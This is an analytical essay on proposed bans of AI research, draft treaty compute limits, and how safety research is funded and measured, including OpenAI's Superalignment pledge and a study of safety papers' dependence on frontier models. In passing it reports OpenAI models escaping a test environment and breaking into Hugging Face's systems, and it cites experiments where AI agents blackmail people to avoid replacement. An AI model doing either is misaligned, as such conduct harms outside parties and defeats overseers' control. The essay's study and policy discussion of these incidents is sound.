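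This definition describes a finished system, so a researcher can't tell from it which of today's projects to stop. A student who helps chatbots remember long conversations is not building superintelligence, but someone who is building it might use the student's results. The statement's supporters could reasonably reply that a public appeal should settle the goal and leave the details to lawmakers.

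The campaign continued in September 2026, when Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. A day later three organisations published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a call for governments to limit recursive self-improvement (the use of AI systems to build better AI systems). Inspectors could at least look for that activity now, whereas superintelligence does not yet exist.

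### Limits on training in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI first limits training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers report the run beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
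| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The draft would bar anyone from keeping more than sixteen such chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the draft would have prohibited it. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations.

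These limits apply whether or not a project is benign. The draft treats any unauthorised training above them as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A company that needed 10^25 operations to train a weather model would have to ask for an exemption, while someone training a small model to write fraudulent emails would need no permission. The coalition's technical body could grant exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considered safe, but either the United States or China could veto them.

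Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Inspectors can measure computing power instead, but a fixed limit on it allows more capable models as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could train it in a week without telling an inspector. Finke (2026) likewise notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computing power alone would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models.

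### Two versions of the research restrictions

Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research as well as training. There are two published versions, one in Scher and colleagues' paper and the other on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The differences matter a great deal to researchers outside the leading companies.

| Subject | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
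|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Improvements for general-purpose AI that significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing power needed | Any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that raises capabilities or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use |
| Training spread across many places | Methods that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, or that evade the training limits | All such methods, and any method optimised for consumer hardware |
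| AI other than machine learning | Only research that would materially advance toward superintelligence | All of it |
| AI chips | Better designs and manufacturing | The same |
| Specific applications | Permitted and encouraged if they do not advance general cognitive capabilities | No equivalent paragraph |

In both versions of the article, an international body would class each kind of restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and prevent banned research, which they could not fund, teach or publish. Neither version gives a criterion for choosing between the two classes, although the choice could determine whether a laboratory files extra paperwork or closes.

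The website's wording would cover a lot of harmless work. For example, some medical programs diagnose infections by following rules that doctors wrote. They are a form of AI but do not use machine learning, so research to improve them would be restricted. The international body could class the research as controlled and approve it, but someone would still have to review it.

The paper's wording has the opposite weakness. It covers only "significant" gains in capability and "dramatic" savings in computing power, yet much of the progress that worries Scher and colleagues comes in small steps. The newer activation function that Gundlach and colleagues tested cut the computing power needed by a factor of 1.17, which does not seem dramatic. If their gains multiplied, seven improvements of that size would cut it threefold, which is a year's progress at the estimated rate. In their commentary on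 the article, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, which is much closer to the website's version than to the article itself.

### Three invented papers

The first paper presents a program that finds tumours in scans. Its training took 10^20 operations and used standard methods. This is an easy case under the wording in Scher and colleagues' paper, because medical diagnostics are among the applications encouraged in the article, and the training is far below the level that needs approval.

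It would probably also be legal under the website's wording, since the paper improves no frontier method. But suppose several hospitals developed a new way to train the program together without pooling their patients' records. Each hospital trains its own copy and shares only the changes to the model. The website's version would restrict this because it is a distributed training method. The paper's version would restrict it only if it would help someone develop superintelligence outside a monitored facility or evade the training limits, which would depend on how well the method worked for much larger models.

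The second paper describes a training method that needs half the usual computing power. The researchers tested it only on medical scans, and their title mentions only cancer, but nothing in the method is specific to medicine. The website's version covers the method if it also improves the training of frontier models. Under the paper's version, a reviewer must decide whether the method would work for general-purpose AI and whether halving the computing power is "dramatic".

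Trying a new method on a language model is the obvious way to find out whether it makes general-purpose training cheaper, but that experiment may itself be restricted research. The reviewer would then have to guess, or ask the international body to run the test in secret. The Transformer's history suggests that guesses based on a method's first application can be badly wrong.

The third paper presents an interpretability tool that, among other things, identifies parts of a model that have stopped learning. Developers can cut the cost of training by 30% by skipping those parts. The researchers' purpose is safety, but neither version of Article VIII exempts safety research. The version on the website clearly covers the saving if the tool works on frontier models. The version in the paper might not, because 30% is a modest improvement, though its authors' commentary suggests they would want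 to cover it.

A sensible reviewer might class this work as controlled and let the researchers publish what they learned about the model, but not how to speed up training. This would work only if readers could not easily derive the speed-up from the rest of the paper. Even if the full paper were published, no developer could use the new technique in a run above 10^22 operations until the technical body added it to the approved list.

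Someone counting papers by topic would label the first two as medicine and the third as safety, giving a benign share of 100%. If the new methods also work on frontier models, the website's version restricts two of the three.

### What the authors leave open

In his later paper on verification, Scher deliberately takes no position on which research governments should restrict. One of the draft treaty's authors also acknowledged in an online discussion that the team has no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII.

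In the same discussion, a reader suggested several tests. One was to ban a system if other researchers could copy it into another domain and it worked well there. This test would catch the cheaper training method and many ordinary image-recognition networks, since the same network can often learn to find either tumours or cracks in a bridge.

The treaty's technical body could revise the definitions as AI changed. In urgent cases its director could move the boundary of restricted research immediately, and the change could stand for up to 30 days before the governing council had to approve it. Some power like this seems necessary, because nobody can list next year's methods in advance. But it means a permitted project could become banned even if the project itself stayed the same.

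Scher lists 28 ways to check whether researchers obey such restrictions, and two would also help researchers learn where the boundary lies. Organisations doing high-risk work could register their plans with inspectors before starting and submit their results before publishing. Registration would prevent honest mistakes and leave cheats with less of an excuse, since any violation would mean either that the inspectors had misjudged the plan or that the researcher had avoided registering it.

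However, Scher acknowledges that predicting what research will lead to is inherently difficult. Reviewers have more evidence by the time of publication, but by then the researchers know the result, and a ban has to rely on them not to share it.

### Legal and practical objections

Soon after the pause letter appeared, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that no American agency had clear authority to order a moratorium. Congress has broader powers, but companies would challenge any moratorium in court. They might argue that the First Amendment, which protects speech and the receipt of information, gives them a right to train models on lawfully obtained data. The commentary calls that argument good but untested.

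A ban on research faces a harder constitutional problem than a limit on training, because it also restricts what people may publish and teach. Scher and colleagues point to existing American restrictions. Export law can require a licence before someone shares controlled technology with a foreigner, even inside the United States, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose what is in their patent applications. They acknowledge that nobody has settled whether the government can constitutionally impose nuclear secrecy on ideas that private citizens develop independently. The government has restricted sensitive research before, but a ban on publishing AI methods would be much broader, and the 1996 ruling that protected encryption source code as speech suggests it might not survive in court.

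The Brookings commentary also argues that a moratorium would be nearly impossible to enforce without whistleblowers, because data and computing power are easy to obtain and have countless lawful uses. Scher and colleagues disagree about computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a handful of companies make most of them, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. I think their argument is stronger for large training runs, at least while training needs that many chips.

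The objection is much stronger against a research ban. About half of the inventions Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

If Anyone Builds It's *Why a research ban?* replies that a ban does not have to be perfect. It suggests that outlawing the publication of clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Scher is less optimistic and estimates that a credible agreement would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. Both figures are guesses. Even 1% could be worrying if the remaining researchers had capable AI systems to help them.

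A moratorium in the United States alone would also leave other countries free to continue, as the Brookings commentary points out. Scher and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every country. They admit that the political will does not exist and propose to begin with less demanding steps.

Such an agreement would give governments new powers to track chips and researchers, which they could abuse. Scher and colleagues think an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave a few people in control of superintelligence. That argument will persuade only those who think someone is likely to build superintelligence soon. Scher warns that governments could use some of his verification methods for political repression, and that even well-meaning inspectors could damage legal research.

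### What a percentage could add

Once someone has written a rule, an estimate of the share of research it covers would help to plan the reviewing. Suppose a country's researchers write 20,000 AI papers a year, and the narrower version of Article VIII restricts 3% of them, or 600. An automated screen sends reviewers 90% of the restricted papers and, by mistake, 5% of the others. The reviewers receive 540 restricted papers and 970 others. If each paper takes two days and a reviewer works 220 days a year, the country needs 14 reviewers.

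If the broader version restricts 10% of the same papers, reviewers receive 1,800 restricted papers and 900 harmless ones, and the country needs 25 reviewers. A government would want to know this before signing, and researchers whose harmless papers are sent for review would want to know how long they might wait.

But the 3% and the 10% come from the two rules, so they can't be reasons for choosing between them. A ban on weather forecasting might also spare 97% of AI research, and it would do nothing to prevent superintelligence. A government might prefer the narrower rule because it spares more research, or the broader one because it fears that many small improvements will add up to a dangerous system. The choice depends on how much harm the extra papers restricted by the broader rule could do and how much good they would bring.

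A rule can also do more harm than the share of papers it leaves unrestricted would suggest. Both versions of Article VIII restrict better AI chips and cheaper ways to train general-purpose models. A laboratory working on tumour detection could legally continue, and its work would count as unrestricted, but it might have to use older chips and more expensive training. The Brookings commentary lists drug development and medical diagnosis among the benefits that a moratorium could delay, and Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up some benefits.

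Enforcement depends more on how many people are involved than on shares. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, that some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The 5,000 are equivalent to 7% of the conference attendees, or 0.05% of ten million people with basic knowledge. A campaigner could quote the smaller percentage to make the restrictions sound gentler, but inspectors would still have 5,000 people to interview.

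Percentages can work well in a rule when inspectors can measure what they refer to. Scher suggests, for example, that an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data, to make the model less useful for AI research. Inspectors would still need a definition of code and a way to verify the data, but they would not have to predict what a paper might lead to.

Neither the proposals discussed here nor the campaigns behind them rely on a measured benign share. An official body may have used one, but no example has come to light. The figure would be most useful for persuasion, since politicians might accept a moratorium more readily if they knew that most AI research could continue. They would need an estimate that is based on the rule's actual wording and accounts for the benign research it would probably restrict by mistake.

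A benign share would also be a poor guide to when a moratorium should end. Finke argues that a condition for relaxing an agreement should reflect the true level of risk even when companies with money at stake are trying to meet it by any means. Suppose an agreement allowed larger training runs once 30% of a company's publications were about safety. A company that published 20 safety papers and 80 others could reach 30% by withholding 34 of the others. Finke recommends a fixed period, with governments setting up an organisation at the start to work out the conditions for what follows.

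## Does it help to decide which research to fund or speed up?

Knowing what share of past research was benign is little help in choosing grants, because a funder has to predict what the next project will change. Campaigners and companies have nevertheless put shares into budget demands and pledges.

### Speeding up protection

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that it is probably impossible to prevent a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed differential development, or slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

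Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for funders and regulators. They distinguish technologies that increase a risk from three kinds that reduce it:

- A safety technology modifies the risky technology, as when developers train a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons.
- A defensive technology leaves the risky one alone but limits the damage. If AI helped people design pathogens, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would be defensive.
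- A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. A narrow program that reads X-rays could substitute for a general-purpose AI agent that reads them.

Of these three AI examples, only the chatbot training would reliably count as AI safety research. The AI Safety Research Tracker would put the X-ray program under "general capabilities", and DNA screening may not be AI research at all. A funder trying to raise the safety share of AI research could therefore overlook two of the three ways to reduce a risk.

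Sandbrink and colleagues add that the approach works only if someone can anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible. The 2024 journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, keeps this conclusion (Sandbrink, 2024).

Sandberg, one of the co-authors, suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that prediction is easiest when a technology acts directly on a known problem. For example, researchers can foresee that large quantum computers will be able to break nearly all current encryption, so they are developing codes that can withstand them.

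The uses of other research are much harder to predict. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg expects predictions to be least reliable for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects. Much of AI is in that category.

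People also disagree about which technologies are defensive. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) reports hearing well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, because they might help humans keep up with AI. He has heard others call them "obviously" offensive, because a company or government could use them to control people. Even a shield against nuclear missiles might make the country that has it more willing to strike first.

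In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, since it could advise on policy and speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology (machines built with atomic precision). Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on it as differential development, and wonders whether people apply that label according to whatever worries them most at the time.

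He still accepts the idea in some cases. Flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering clearly reduce risk, and he finds existing technologies fairly easy to judge. He is concerned about long-range bets on new technologies, because funders increasingly use the label to award money. He recommends that several independent groups evaluate each line of work and re-evaluate it at regular intervals.

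### Ranking projects

Differential development requires a funder to estimate how far each project would bring forward protection and how far it would bring forward danger. Suppose a funder can afford two of these three proposals, all with invented numbers:

| Proposal | Label | Protection arrives earlier by | Danger arrives earlier by | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for detecting deceptive AI | Safety | 6 weeks | 1 week | 5 weeks |
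| A method for making AI agents more reliable | Safety | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | −2 weeks |
| Faster software for screening DNA orders | Other | 3 weeks | 0 weeks | 3 weeks |

If the funder chose by label, it would support the first two, for a safety share of 100% and a net gain of three weeks. Supporting the first and third would give a safety share of 50% but a net gain of eight weeks.

The subtraction is crude because it assumes a week of earlier protection exactly cancels a week of earlier danger, even though the two may involve different threats. A funder would also have to allow for cost, the chance of failure, and the possibility that someone else would pay for the work anyway. But even rough estimates like these can help a funder choose between proposals, which the safety share of the whole portfolio can't do.

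Funders will often get these estimates wrong. Sandberg sees an advantage in having many funders, because a good project needs only one to recognise it. If each of five funders independently has a 40% chance of backing a good project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92%. But if each also has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a protective one, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. To avoid funding harmful projects, Sandberg proposes that funders coordinate, or at least share what they know.

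### The demand for a third

The most prominent demand for a fixed share is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, which was released in 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024. The paper calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

They also write that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. They cite two sources from Georgetown University's CSET: a 2022 study of research clusters in three areas of AI safety, and ETO's Almanac, the source of the 2% count.

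The publication figure cannot justify the budget figure, because it measures papers rather than money and the proposed third covers a wider range of work, including defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks and ways to build in the values of the many populations AI will affect. Even if papers did track money, the cited range is too wide to show how big a change is being proposed, since raising safety's share to a third would be an 11-fold increase from 3% but a 33-fold increase from 1%.

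The stated reason for giving safety a third is that this would be comparable to what companies and funders spend on AI capabilities. The two amounts would be comparable only if capabilities also received about a third, with the rest going to other work, such as applications. If everything outside safety went to capabilities, safety would get half as much as capabilities.

Bengio and colleagues' stronger argument is that larger models will not solve many of the safety problems automatically, and that researchers have done comparatively little work on them, so additional research may make progress. This claim about what extra money would achieve does not depend on any percentage, and a funder can test it by looking at the problems and the people available to work on them.

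A fixed share also ties the safety budget to the size of the rest of the research budget. Bengio and colleagues note that investment in training leading models was tripling every year. If a company's whole research budget grew that fast, spending a third of it on safety would mean tripling safety spending every year, whether or not the company could find enough good projects. A company that cut its capabilities research would be allowed to cut its safety research as well. However, the rule is simple, and outsiders could check it more easily than a company's private judgement about what safety requires, provided they agreed on what counted as safety research.

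### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. By May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

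*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing a half-dozen anonymous sources, that the team never received anything close to 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

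One of Kahn's sources said the company never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the fourth year. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and OpenAI's total computing power then doubled annually. Over four years, OpenAI could do 1,500 units of work. If the team got 20% of the secured computing power each year, it could do 80 units over the four years, or 5.3% of the total. If it got 5% each year, it could do 20 units, or 1.3%.

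On the third reading, OpenAI could not have broken its promise after ten months, although disbanding the team made the promise hard to keep. The company later told US senators that the pledge had been for safety work across the company over several years, not for one team. That lets OpenAI count any work it chooses to call safety towards the promised share. A useful pledge would have stated the amount of computing power, the dates, and who was entitled to use it.

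OpenAI gave a different 20% figure in August 2026, after its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI began to monitor more of its internal work with advanced models. Automated systems check a model's written reasoning and internal state, and alert staff to anything suspicious. OpenAI says this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

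The 20% is computing power used to run the monitoring, not a research budget. It is measured against the work being monitored, and OpenAI has not revealed how much of its work that covers. If the monitored work took up a tenth of the company's computing power, the monitoring would add only 2% to the total. The figure has a clearer meaning than the 2023 pledge because OpenAI first decided what to monitor and then worked out how much computing power that took. If a more efficient method caught the same problems, the percentage would fall without making anyone less safe.

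### The next grant

Whether safety research deserves more money depends on its marginal value, meaning what the next dollar would achieve. This can be very different from the average value of the dollars already spent. Many people think it deserves more because its share of AI research is low, but the share doesn't measure marginal value.

A simple model shows when the argument works. Suppose a funder spends s on safety and c on other AI research, and each field has diminishing returns, so that every doubling of its budget adds the same benefit:

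total benefit = a × ln(s) + b × ln(c)

Here a and b measure how much doubling the funding is worth in each field. The next dollar adds a/s if it goes to safety and b/c if it goes elsewhere, so the best safety share is a / (a + b). If safety now gets 2% of the money, the next dollar should go to safety unless b is more than 49 times a. A low share is therefore a fairly good argument for more safety funding if returns diminish this way. But a third is the best share only if b is twice a, and counting papers can't measure either number. Someone who thinks capabilities research does net harm would make b negative, and under the model, the best choice would then be to spend as little on it as possible.

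Returns do not always diminish from the start. Sandberg observes that the first studies in a new area often produce large gains in knowledge, while some technologies need a lot of investment before they improve much. If a safety method will work only after $50 million of engineering, a $1 million grant may achieve nothing, even if the method is highly neglected.

The value of an extra dollar also depends on what it buys. The Superalignment team had about 25 people and too few chips, so another chip might have helped it more than another researcher. A university group with unused chips would need another researcher more, even if both groups had the same share of their institution's budget.

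### A rule for individual proposals

The US National Science Foundation has screened research proposals without using percentages. Its 2023 call for research on safe learning-enabled systems excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly by improving standard performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

Under this rule, a proposal to make a self-driving car safer by improving its recognition of pedestrians would probably be ineligible. A proposal to make the car slow down when its confidence in an identification is low would probably qualify, because it could prevent accidents even if recognition did not improve. The rule directs public money to work that companies have less commercial reason to do, since most developers already want more accurate models. It also avoids relying on capability gains, which can make a language model better at deceiving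 people, as the AI Safety Book points out.

Under the rule, reviewers judge how a project improves safety, which is easier to tell from a proposal than the project's long-run effect. Because the rule doesn't depend on that effect, it doesn't ban capability externalities. An interpretability tool could qualify even if engineers later used it mostly to build stronger models. Reviewers also can't use the rule to rank the proposals that qualify, so they still have to decide which would help most.

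### Does safety research need stronger models?

Some people defend capabilities research by arguing that it makes safety research possible. If they are right, a funder who cares only about safety might want to speed up some capabilities work. In 2023 Anthropic said that a major reason it exists is the need for safety research on the most advanced, or "frontier", systems, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

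*Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 online debate about pausing AI in which similar arguments came up. One participant, Nora Belrose, argued that theorising about alignment before interesting AI systems existed had led researchers into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that some of the early theory had been right. People who disagree with Anthropic and Altman hold that safety and capabilities are largely separate, so safety researchers can make progress with theory and older models, while new capabilities mainly add danger.

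A September 2026 study tested both views on 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual reviews of technical safety research. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored how much each one's main result depended on advanced AI. It could not decide on 44, which left 477. The scale had four levels:

1. The result did not depend on experiments with AI models, as in a 2022 paper that defines reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a goal) mathematically.
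2. Models behind the frontier were enough. One paper in this class trained small or older models, including Llama 2, to resist unforeseen attacks.
3. Stronger models made the research better, but weaker ones also showed the main result. Anthropic's experiments on AI agents that blackmail people to avoid replacement got this score, because the behaviour also appeared in less advanced models.
4. The result required a frontier model. The example is OpenAI's work on training o1, then its most advanced reasoning model, to think through safety rules before answering.

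| Group | Stronger models not needed (1–2) | Stronger models helped (3) | Frontier model required (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 contributions | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| 96 most cited | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| With an author at a frontier company | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |

The 96 most cited contributions, roughly the top quarter by citations per year among those with citation data, include seven of the 13 that required a frontier model. This fits the view that advanced models matter most for important work, but researchers may also cite a paper because it comes from a famous company or tests a widely discussed model.

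The differences between subfields are more useful to a funder than the overall figures. All 43 contributions on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. In evaluations and benchmarks, 62.5% scored 3, which makes sense because evaluators usually want to know what the newest models can do. Research on controlling and monitoring AI required a frontier model most often, in 8.9% of contributions. A weak model may be unable to get around safeguards, so it isn't a good test of them.

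### What the scores can support

A language model assigned the scores, and the author had checked only ten of them by hand. The author and the model agreed on five and differed by one level on the rest. The model's score was higher in four of those five, so the 32.9% figure for the third level may be too high. None of the ten involved the top score, so the model's accuracy in assigning it is untested.

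The author also had the model score a random sample of 100 contributions under three sets of instructions. It placed none at the top level under the standard instructions or a version that favoured low scores, and five under a version that favoured high scores. The share at the third level ranged from 30% to 40%. If 5% of the other 464 contributions in the full study should also have received the top score, the total requiring a frontier model would rise from 13 to about 36, or 7.5%, which is still a small minority.

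These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the first view, that safety research generally has to use frontier models. But the study can't show that safety research would have done as well without capability progress, because models behind the frontier are often former frontier models. Llama 2 looked modest by 2024, but nobody could have experimented on it before its release in 2023. The share scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% in 2019–2022 to 61.3% in 2023, around when capable chat models became widely available, and then stayed roughly level. Older advances in capability evidently changed safety research a great deal, but more recent ones did not make it noticeably more dependent on the frontier.

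The top score can also be temporary. OpenAI needed o1 to study safety reasoning in 2024, but researchers could later run similar experiments on cheaper reasoning models. For such work, waiting a year may be an alternative to building a stronger model sooner, unless the danger arrives within that year.

The findings also count against the strong form of the opposite view, that safety and capabilities are separate. Stronger models helped with about a third of all the contributions and almost half of the most cited ones. The study measured only how much safety research gained from capabilities, not how much capabilities gained from safety research.

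The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, where researchers are most likely to need models that nobody else has. Of the 477 contributions, 268 date from 2025, so the overall percentages mostly describe recent research.

The results are more useful for deciding how to equip researchers than for deciding whether to speed up capabilities. Stronger models can help a safety project without the funder paying to build one, because the project may only need access to an existing model. Of the most cited contributions whose models the study could identify, 72% used both open models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which their developers control. A grant for evaluating AI agents should therefore probably include money for access to several current models, while a grant for theory could spend that money on another researcher.
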